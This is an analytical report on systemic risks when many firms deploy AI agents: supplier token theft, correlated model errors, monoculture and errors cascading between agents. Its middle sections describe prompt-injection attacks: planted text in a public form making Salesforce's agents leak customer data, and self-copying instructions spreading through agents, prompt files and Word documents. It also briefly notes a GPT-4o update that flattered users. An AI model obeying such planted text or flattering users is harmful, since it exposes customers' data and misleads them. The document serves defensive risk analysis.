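The table's figures for reach don't show a trend because they count different things and come from different stages of each investigation. Only Drift was a customer-facing agent. In each of the first three cases, a supplier held many clients' tokens for a shared customer system. Microsoft also describes thieves who telephoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded them to approve a malicious application. That method gives access to one firm at a time, whereas a single break-in at a supplier gave access to hundreds.

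### How planted text could pass between agents

An attacker who can make an agent misuse its own token may not need to steal one. In prompt injection, the attacker places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and does not always distinguish between them. The planted text may be invisible to people (Fortune, 2026).

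A weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agents, could let an outsider extract a firm's customer data without stealing a password or getting anyone to click on anything. The outsider could submit text through the firm's public enquiry form, and the text would be saved as a record in its customer system. When an agent later read the record in its normal work, the text could make it send other customer data out of the firm. Researchers at the security company Zenity found the weakness. Zenity reported it in June 2026 and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026).

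An attacker could have exploited this weakness at many firms by sending the same text to every firm with the same set-up, without any agent passing the text on. It is harder for an instruction to spread from agent to agent. If a passenger hides one in a complaint to an airline, the airline's agent must both obey it and repeat it in its message to the hotel's agent, which must then do the same with the next agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that a single planted text could travel a long way on networks where agents constantly read each other's posts, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

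Whether malicious text from a compromised integration spreads between agents depends on how many agents receive it and how many of those obey and repeat it. Suppose each affected agent passes the text to 20 others. If one in 50 of these obeys and repeats it, each affected agent affects 0.4 others on average, and the spread soon dies out. If one in ten does, each affects two others on average, and the number of newly affected agents doubles at every step until few unaffected agents remain.

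Links between firms' agents are still rare, which keeps the first of these numbers low. Shared customer systems normally keep each client's records separate, which limits how much they raise that number. Text planted in the hotel's records would reach the hotel's other agents, but it would reach the airline's only through a message or a shared document.

### Laboratory tests

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that planted text can copy itself through a group of agents. They simulated applications in which the first agent read an outside document and the others refined its output. Using 120 user requests, they compared two kinds of planted text, one that told each agent to pass it on and one that did not.

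When every agent saw the full message history, the self-copying text had a 14% higher success rate than text without the copying instruction in GPT-4o tests involving scams, false content and links to malicious software. With the older GPT-3.5, it was about three times as successful. When agents saw only part of the history, its success fell by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to repeat the text broke the chain. Text without the copying instruction rarely got past the second agent.

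More attacks failed against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but often because GPT-3.5 made mistakes, such as copying text incorrectly. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring attacks, but when it followed an attacker's instructions, it carried out the harmful task more reliably. A more capable model can therefore do more damage even if it recognises more attacks.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs and one began with the planted text. The text reached every agent in about five rounds in a town of ten, and in about 11 rounds in a town of 50. But it soon disappeared unless it could influence which memories the agents treated as important, so how an agent's memory works can determine whether text spreads.

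These tests used models that are now old and did not involve real firms. Newer work suggests that the problem persists in later models. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that planted text could spread through the files where agents keep instructions and notes between sessions. They used a simulated team of six coding agents, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* stresses that this was not a real-world attack.

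The researcher Håkon Måløy showed something similar with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that the assistant copied hidden instructions from one document into the next, which could then affect anyone who used that document as a source. Since firms constantly exchange documents, the instructions could spread between firms that haven't deliberately connected their agents.

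### Attempts on Moltbook

In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 public posts from roughly the first 72 hours of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. One account wrote 60 posts, almost all identical, which asked agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

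The 506 posts are attempts, and Riegler and Gautam do not show how many agents obeyed them. Their warning that attackers could take control of more than a million inactive agents and use them in attacks is speculation.

A test by Zenity came closer to measuring success. Its researchers published posts linking to their own harmless site, which received more than 1,000 separate agent connections within a week, according to The Decoder. Each connection came from an agent that had read a post and followed the link. The posts that worked told a story, and crude planted instructions failed. *Got a Secret?* (2026) likewise reports that persuasion worked far better than prompt injection on Moltbook. A count of obvious instructions may therefore include many posts that no agent would obey and miss the more dangerous ones.

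Zenity's test did not show the message spreading between agents, because the agents visited a site but did not have to pass the message on. Moltbook's agents also have more freedom than a typical hotel's agent, because their owners let them read strangers' posts and choose what to do.

There is no confirmed public case of planted text passing from one firm's customer-facing agent to another's and causing harm there. The evidence that this could happen comes from experiments so far, whereas attackers have repeatedly stolen tokens from suppliers. A real case might be hard to recognise. If an airline's agent passed planted text to a hotel's, the airline's logs would record an odd outgoing message and the hotel's an odd incoming instruction, but neither firm would see both. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between agents can fail in ways that no single organisation's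 controls can address.

### Is this just ordinary supply-chain risk?

Much of this risk comes from firms' long-standing dependence on outside software. AI agents did not create the forgotten credentials, the stores of clients' tokens or the slow warnings. After the Drift theft, a security executive told CyberScoop that the abuse of tokens and links between cloud services was a well-known blind spot. Klue's clients suffered the same kind of loss as Drift's through a product that was not a customer-facing agent.

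Agents may make the losses larger because they need more permissions. Trend Micro, a security company with an interest in selling protection, says an ordinary integration might need only contact details, whereas an AI sales assistant typically also needs emails, calendars, past conversations and details of deals. This is plausible, but the cases do not prove it. Drift's customers could connect it to hundreds of services, while FINRA lists nine that Klue was linked to, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. A fair test would compare the permissions firms give agents with those they give older products for the same job.

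The Drift thief copied records, but some tokens also let an agent issue refunds or cancel bookings. A thief with such a token could do either at every client of the supplier, within the limits each firm had set.

The clearest difference from older programs is that agents may act on text they read from strangers. An older program that copies a complaint into a customer record treats every word as data. Software flaws can sometimes let an attacker turn data into commands, but a programmer can usually find and fix them. An agent's job is to read the complaint and decide what to do about it, so the firm cannot simply forbid it to respond to what customers write.

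This difference also affects the clean-up. Revoking a stolen token immediately ends the thief's access through it, as it did for Drift's Salesforce connections. But planted text can stay in a customer record after the attacker has gone, and the hotel's agent may read it again the next time that guest gets in touch.

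## Do different firms' agents make the same mistakes?

An agent can make mistakes even when it is online and secure. Suppose the airline's agent must check a passenger's passport before rebooking them, and wrongly rejects it because the surname has four words. If the hotel's agent makes the same mistake, the passenger loses both the seat and the room, and neither firm sees anything unusual in its own records. How often this happens depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated, meaning how much more likely one agent is to get a case wrong when another has.

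### Why firms may all choose the same model and lose by it

Each firm has a good reason to pick the most accurate model it can find, but the result can be bad for all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best person left on its list. Two firms that use their own staff make different mistakes, but two that use the algorithm have the same list, so the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice.

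Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used staff. In an invented example, each firm gets a hire worth 10 when both use staff. If only one switches to the algorithm, it gets a hire worth 11 and its rival gets one worth 8. If both switch, each gets a hire worth 9. Each firm does better by switching, whether its rival uses staff (11 instead of 10) or the algorithm (9 instead of 8), so both switch and end up with worse hires than if both had kept using staff.

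The result requires two mild conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the favourite on either list is on average better than the runner-up. The later firm therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the second choice on a shared list. The second condition is that a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. The proof sets the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. But when both firms use the algorithm, each faces a stronger rival than when both use their own staff, so both do worse. This can happen without any failure, unlike in the usual comparison with a crop disease that wipes out a single variety.

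Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that firms' selfish choices can at worst halve the total value of the people they hire, provided every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the sources break that condition badly enough, the loss has no limit.

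The hiring model applies to customer service only where firms compete for something scarce. An airline that grants a refund takes nothing from a hotel. But firms have the same incentive in both settings. Each tests models on its own cases and buys the best one, with no reason to consider how its choice affects the variety of models in use across firms.

### How correlation bunches errors together

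Suppose *n* firms have agents that each get a fraction *p* of cases wrong. On any single case, some share of the firms errs. The variance of that share, which measures how much it swings from one case to the next, is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance for one agent. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between two firms' errors on the same case, averaged over all pairs of firms. It is 0 if one agent's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if all the agents err on exactly the same cases. As more firms join, the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks because their separate mistakes fall on different cases, but the standalone ρ term does not shrink.

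With 100 firms and an error rate of 2%, the share of firms whose agents get a case wrong has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points if the errors are independent, and almost every case goes wrong at six firms or fewer. If the correlation between firms' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The average share is 2% either way, so a firm that tests only its own agent cannot tell whether the agent's errors are correlated with those of other firms' agents.

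| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation with 10 firms | With 100 firms | With 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| 0.1 | 6.1 points | 4.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 10.4 points | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 1 | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |

Even a weak correlation between the mistakes of different firms' agents removes most of the protection that comes from having many firms. When the correlation (ρ) is 0.1, ten thousand firms give no more protection than ten independent ones. When it is 0.5, a hundred firms give about as much protection as two independent ones.

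A standard deviation five times the average means that most cases go right at nearly every firm and a few go wrong at many firms at once, but the formula doesn't determine how many firms. If all agents share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, with a 2% error rate in both, then ρ is 0.5 and one case in a hundred goes wrong at all 100 firms. If instead 4% of cases are hard, each agent independently gets a hard case wrong half the time, and no agent errs on the rest, the average is again 2% and ρ is 0.49, but each hard case goes wrong at only about half of the firms.

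After one firm's agent wrongly refuses the passenger with the long surname, the chance that the next firm's agent also does so is about a half, whether the agents share a judgement or the case is merely hard and each errs independently. The chance that the next four all refuse wrongly is still about a half if they share a judgement, but only one in 16 if they err independently.

Financial losses also carry some risk that adding more firms cannot remove. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that this risk remains however many agents there are. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They assume that each agent causes some losses of its own and that a shock occasionally hits all the agents that share an AI model. They measure risk as the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days.

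Suppose ordinary mistakes cost each firm $1,000 a day on average, and on 1% of days a fault in the shared model costs every firm another $100,000. Each firm then loses $2,000 a day on average, and about $21,000 a day over the worst 5% of days. Adding firms does not lower the average over the worst days, because the shared fault hits every firm at once, and an insurer that covered them all would have to pay them all at the same time. Without the shared fault, that average would fall towards $1,000 as more firms joined. These numbers are illustrative, as are Nagaraj and Lee's. Their theorem establishes that there is a floor below which adding firms cannot reduce the average, but how high it is for real agents has to be measured.

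### What tests of the models have found

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the AI company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). On HELM, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

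Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often than this. But more accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. A list of suppliers can therefore miss models that make the same mistakes. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If a firm had kept one of these models as a backup for the other, it would have got the same mistakes from both.

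Kim and colleagues' 60% figure is not an estimate of ρ, because it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both erred, whereas ρ depends on how often two agents err on the same case. Two models could err together no more often than chance and still always choose the same wrong option. If the decision is whether to grant a refund, two wrong agents always agree, so the rate would be 100% whatever the value of ρ. The study's models are also old by now, and the newest ones in its hiring test date from 2024.

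The correlation between models' forecasting errors looks more like ρ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models got right with very high confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was still 0.78.

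Part of the 0.78 correlation comes from the method. Both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always guessed close to 50% would also have highly correlated errors. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models have more in common than people do. Still, 0.78 is probably too high to use in the formula for a refund agent.

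Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used almost the same formula as the one above. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, but models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than others. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the provider.

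Other comparisons give much lower values. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other, while one cluster of models averaged 0.90. Older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in Spiro's test. The correlation between two suppliers' models therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, so a firm can't rely on a single published figure.

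A firm might hope to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to predict which models do, using 38 models from 20 providers, including the fairly recent GPT-5.6. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than separately. Texts with similar structure compress better together because the compression program can reuse what they share. Pairs of models whose replies shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the link was modest.

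Tieman and Markou then let groups of five models vote. Groups chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups not chosen for variety. Choosing for variety thus removed about a tenth of the errors. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the available models vary so little. Their tests did not include agents that use tools, and a firm's agent normally relies on one model's answer instead of a vote.

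### Shared habits or hard questions?

Models may agree on wrong answers simply because some questions are hard and some wrong options are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a different estimate of how often models would agree by chance. It used a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Once the analysis allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

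This might mean that the models are nearly independent, or that they share errors that the method attributes to the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data fit both explanations. When they ran the method on OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, even though these models probably share much of their design and training. The method had attributed the models' common errors to hard questions. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If all the models in a test share a blind spot, the results look the same as if the questions were hard.

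They also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can account for any pattern of agreement. A single figure for "monoculture" is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. Tieman and Markou's baseline is stricter than random choice, because they use the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer.

For the firms in the example, the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the harm. The variance formula includes every joint error regardless of cause, and a passenger whom ten firms refuse is stranded either way. But if the agents fail because they share a model's tendencies, a firm can protect its customers by buying a different model. If they fail because the scan is blurred, a different model will probably fail too, whether it replaces the first or checks its work, so the firm needs a better scan or a person.

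### Tests closer to customer service

Handling bookings differs from answering multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer and no consequences. A booking agent has to ask for missing details, call the right tools and stop at the right point. Tests of such agents mostly compare the kinds of mistakes the agents make, without reporting whether different models fail on the same cases.

Tests have found shared tendencies in the mistakes agents make. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers six models in six fields, including customer service. The best set-up scored 74.8 out of 100. In more than half of their failures, the strongest models left out a required action. For instance, an airline's agent might understand that a passenger wants an upgrade fee refunded but never call the refund tool. Weaker models more often called the wrong tool. The pattern held across three software frameworks,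 so it probably comes more from the models than from the frameworks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also tested models on ambiguous requests. Many took a plausible action when they should have asked what the user meant, and stronger models did not reliably ask more often. In one task, the agent could respond either to a customer's email or on a linked internal ticket. The safe course was to ask first, but one model wrote in both places instead. Similarly, if a passenger writes "cancel it" about a trip with a flight and a hotel, the agents at both firms might act without asking what the passenger means.

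The evidence is mixed. *FAMA* (2026) reports that, in tests modelled on customer service, the most common kind of failure differed between models, particularly open-source ones. Even where agents fail in the same way, ρ may be low. For example, two agents that each miss one refund in fifty contribute to a systemic problem only if they tend to miss the same passengers' refunds.

### What a firm's own rules and data change

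Two firms that use the same model still give it different instructions, records and limits, so the same model error can lead to different outcomes. If the model misreads a surname, an airline may have to refuse the passenger because the name must match the passport, while a hotel can accept a booking number instead. In such cases, the firms' decisions are less correlated than their models' errors.

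Different prompt wording alone may do less. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which changing the prompt did not restore variety to the code that a single model wrote. Firms that buy from the same supplier may even use the same wording. Nagaraj and Lee list shared prompt templates, tools and models among the causes of a whole fleet of agents failing together. The airline and the hotel in the example have the same supplier, so their agents may differ only in the policy documents each firm uploaded.

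Private rules can also make agents less accurate. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), every model's accuracy fell sharply on questions whose answers depended on the insurer's own information. Suppose that private rules double the error rate from 2% to 4% but cut ρ from 0.5 to 0.1. Across 100 firms, the standard deviation of the share of firms making a mistake falls from about 10 percentage points to 6.5. Mass failures become rarer, but customers overall experience twice as many mistakes. A firm that looks only at its own figures would see the higher error rate but not the lower risk of mass failure.

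Shared data can lead different firms' agents to make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which every agent read the same false commentary about an asset's value. With only AI agents trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders. When the information was accurate or neutral, the same models kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. Agents that all read one flight-status feed would likewise agree with each other even if no two used the same model, which would help when the feed was right but cause harm when it was wrong.

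Estimating ρ for customer service would require sending the same customer cases to several firms' working agents, and none of these studies did that. Until a study does, 0.5 is a plausible figure taken from a trading experiment.

### The customer whom every firm refuses

An average error rate of 2% doesn't show whether different firms' agents wrongly refuse the same customers. If the errors are random, a customer refused by one firm can try another and will nearly always succeed. But if every agent refuses the same people, they can't get service from any firm, which researchers call systemic exclusion. It is most likely to affect customers whose names, documents or ways of speaking are rare in the models' training data.

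*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how models that are accurate overall can make the same mistakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a certain type of identity document, and a developer trains a model on 10,000 random examples. There is a 37% chance that none of the examples includes the document. If none does, every model trained on that data may reject the document, because the data contain no evidence that it is valid. If five developers each gathered their own 10,000 examples, the chance that all five would miss the document is 0.7%.

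Retraining on the same examples helps only when an error came from chance in the training process, not when the data lacked a necessary document. Language models learn from far more than 10,000 examples, but they draw on much the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports on four model families that answered questions about 300 writing systems. Their accuracy differed, but their errors tended in the same direction, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. The questions were about the features of scripts, so the result is only weak evidence of how an agent might treat a name written in one of them.

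The best estimate of how many people a whole market might shut out comes from Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring. They had 20 models from five companies score 60 real résumés against real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When each firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would be 75% if all 20 firms used the same model, and about 0.3% if each firm chose at random.

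Using different models greatly reduced the number of people left without an interview, but that number was still far higher than it would have been if the choices had been independent. Some of those 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, and all the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many customers every airline would wrongly refuse.

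Several economists and philosophers think that fears of exclusion are overdone. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. In their model, applicants are better off on average when all firms use the same algorithm, because anyone who receives one offer receives many and can take their favourite. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found a job liked it best when all firms used a single model. The firms do worse, because they miss good applicants whom a different algorithm would have selected, and some of those applicants get no job.

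Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the same point to reject the argument that monoculture excludes more people. But they concede that if each firm accepts everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people get accepted by at least one firm when firms use different algorithms. They consider this threshold assumption unrealistic for hiring, because it would mean that variety among algorithms creates jobs.

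Much of customer service works by thresholds, so every customer who qualifies can be served. An airline does not have a fixed number of refunds to give out, and one customer's failed identity check does not let another pass. If every agent wrongly rejects the same passport, more people go without service. Peng and Garg's argument fits better when capacity is limited, as when an agent wrongly denies one passenger the last seat on a flight and another passenger gets it. The reassuring results therefore apply better to rebooking after a storm than to refunds, account access or complaints.

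### When a new version reaches every firm at once

Correlations measured over a fixed set of models don't capture errors that begin on a particular day, such as when a supplier updates its model. Suppose 400 hotels use one supplier, each hotel's agent handles 50 cases a day, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 6%. Each hotel goes from an average of one mistake a day to three. Because a hotel would have seen three or more mistakes on about 8% of days before the update, it may not notice the change for a while. Across all the hotels, mistakes rise from about 400 a day to 1,200, an increase the supplier would almost certainly notice if it counted them.

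In purely theoretical work, Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as an accidental shock that hits every agent built on the model at the same time. A real case occurred on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI had not found the problem in its tests before release, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The affected users were mostly people chatting with ChatGPT, and there is no count of firms whose customer service changed. A similar shift in a refund agent could make it agree with every customer who claimed to be owed money.

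Firms that reach a model through an API have some protection because developers often let them stay on a dated version, as some teams in Pan and colleagues' study did. Firms then switch to the new version at different times over weeks or months, and those that switch early can warn the rest. But developers eventually retire old versions, and every firm that has put off the switch then faces the same deadline.

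A shared update can spread a mistake to many firms quickly, but it can also be reversed quickly. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. OpenAI could undo its mistake by restoring the previous version, whereas 400 hotels with 400 different agents would each have to find and fix their own mistakes.

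## How do errors grow when one agent hands work to another?

Errors can also reach agents that would not have made them on their own, when one agent passes on a wrong or ambiguous result and the next acts on it. This happens at a hand-off, when an agent passes a task and its context to another agent or to a person.

### One refund status with three meanings

Suppose the airline's agent finds that the passenger on the cancelled flight may be owed the upgrade fee. It sets the refund status on the booking to "approved", which at this airline means approved for staff review. It sends that status to the hotel's agent, because the room was part of the package, and to the card issuer's agent, which has asked about the dispute. The hotel's agent treats "approved" as final, cancels the room and puts it back on sale. The card issuer's agent closes the dispute. The next morning, the airline's reviewer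 rejects the refund, which leaves the passenger with a seat on the morning flight but no room, refund or open dispute.

| Firm | What "approved" meant to its agent | What the agent did | What it takes to put this right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Ready for staff to review | Sent the status to the other two | A correction, which arrives too late |
| Hotel | The trip is off and the guest has their money back | Cancelled the room and put it on sale | Another free room |
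| Card issuer | The money is on its way | Closed the dispute | A new claim, if the issuer will accept one |

Reid and colleagues call this difference in meaning "semantic divergence". A fixed message format does not remove it, because all three firms can have a "refund status" field that accepts "approved" and still mean different things by that word.

The message also left out that the refund covered only the upgrade and that the passenger was still travelling. The hotel's agent could have asked, but models often fill such gaps themselves. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents' work and found that models guessed how data was organised instead of checking, and replaced missing items with plausible alternatives. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen inside one company. A chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney without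 saying where the contractor lives. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, which is usually correct, so nothing stops it from buying a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

The card issuer's agent could have looked for the payment before closing the dispute. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same failure to check in a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Such failures are easy to miss because, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), runs that produce wrong results often finish without an error signal. In the flight example, each firm's log would show a finished task.

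If all this had happened inside one firm, its staff could have restored the booking. Reid and colleagues point out that when two firms are involved, the one that caused the problem cannot reverse the other's action by itself. It has to ask for help, rely on a contract or take legal action, all of which are far slower than the agents. A hotel that has resold its last room may be unable to help.

### How small error rates add up

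Long tasks often fail even when each step is reliable. If a case takes ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Now suppose a second agent checks every step, and catches and corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a faultless case rises to

0.996¹⁰ ≈ 96%

This gain depends on the checker finding errors that the first agent misses. A checker built on the same model as the first agent may misread the same field. The table assumes that the checker catches 80% of ordinary errors but none that come from a blind spot it shares with the first agent.

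| Share of errors from shared blind spots | Share of all errors caught | Cases with no error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% |
| A quarter | 60% | 92% |
| Half | 40% | 89% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 85% |
| All | 0% | 82% |

Running the checker on a different model does not always fix this. A checker at the hotel that used the hotel's own definition of "approved" would pass the cancellation whichever model it ran on. Checkers can also introduce errors. If the checker catches 80% of errors but wrongly changes 1% of correct steps, only 87% of cases end up correct.

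The 82% figure was calculated as if errors were independent, so it is too low if they are concentrated in hard cases. In the extreme, the same 2% of cases go wrong at every step and the other 98% finish without an error.

Test results for whole tasks give a rough idea of how realistic 98% is. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that single agents succeeded 63% of the time on average on WorkBench, a test of common office activities. If each task had taken ten independent steps, each step would have succeeded about 95% of the time. The nine models tested ranged from small, cheap ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest models probably do better.

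An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is, which Reid and colleagues say matters most in many settings. Two agents can each get 90% of attempts right, with one failing at random and the other always failing on the same tenth of cases. If a tester gives them every case eight times, the first agent gets only 43% of the cases right all eight times, and the second gets 90%. A retry often corrects the first agent's errors but never the second's, so the firm should send the cases the second agent fails on to staff once it has identified them. A retry also has to happen before the agent acts, because a correct second attempt does not restore a room booking that the first attempt cancelled.

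### When one error causes several more

The sums above count only errors that arise within a chain of ten steps. An error that several other agents read can cause several more, and each of those can do the same. Let R be the average number of further errors that each error causes. The first error leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

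1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That gives 2 errors at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. When R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Real errors eventually stop spreading, because there are no more agents or records to affect or because someone steps in.

As with planted text, R is the number of agents reached times the chance that each acts on what it reads. If three agents read a wrong record and each accepts the error 30% of the time, R is 0.9. Giving a fourth agent access raises R to 1.2, although no agent has become less reliable. If better checks then halve the chance of acceptance, R falls to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5. Small changes in R matter most near the threshold. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected total from 5 to 10, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total by only an eighth.

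Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived a similar threshold for groups of agents that repeatedly reuse each other's messages. They followed one false claim at a time. In each round, an agent that receives the claim from another adopts it with probability β, and an agent that has already adopted it drops it with probability δ. The claim starts to spread if

β × k > δ

where k measures how densely messages circulate in the group. Mathematicians call k the spectral radius of the network. If every agent exchanges messages with the same number of others, k is that number.

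When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a group in which every agent could message every other, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. An agent therefore kept the claim for about 40 rounds on average, and the group was far above the threshold. They fitted the model to four ways of connecting agents, and in each, between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted the claim by the end.

These figures would overstate the danger for a hotel's agent that reads one status message once, because it has far fewer chances to adopt the error. The very low value of δ is more worrying for customer service, because it means that agents that had accepted a false claim seldom dropped it. A firm therefore cannot count on later conversations to correct a wrong record.

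Loops make the problem worse. In a one-way chain, k is zero, because an error can reach every later agent but cannot return to an earlier one. In a loop, the card issuer's agent might tell the airline that it has closed the dispute "because the refund was approved". The airline's agent could then treat this notice as confirmation that the refund is final, although the notice only repeats what the airline had said.

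A firm may be able to estimate such risks before it connects its agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents responded to wrong input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through a workflow. Across three Qwen models and six workflows, their ranking of the riskiest conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The airline could run such tests on its own agents but would need the hotel's help to test the hotel's.

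### Why later agents miss earlier mistakes

Failures between agents are common in tests of multi-agent systems. Cemri and others identified 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 records of agents working in seven software frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026). About a third of the failures were miscoordination, Reid and colleagues report. Agents acted against their own stated reasoning, drifted off the task, withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. That is a share of failures, not of tasks, so it doesn't show how often hand-offs go wrong. GitHub's engineers, whom Reid and colleagues also quote, blame a lack of structure in the messages rather than the models' ability. GitHub sells coding agents, so its diagnosis is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

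Many errors begin at the first step. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed the result. Eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and general reasoning. The planners gave 901 wrong answers in 5,384 attempts. Barrak's accuracy figures imply that about 690 final answers were wrong, so the two later agents reduced the number of wrong answers by only about a quarter.

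Later agents also turned correct answers into wrong ones. Gemini alone answered 99% of the programming questions correctly. When it went first in a simple chain, followed by Claude and then GPT-4o, the final score was 72%. The same chain scored 99% when the agents had to hand off work in a structured format. An answer key makes it easy to see which agent went wrong on multiple-choice questions, but Barrak acknowledges that a working system often has none.

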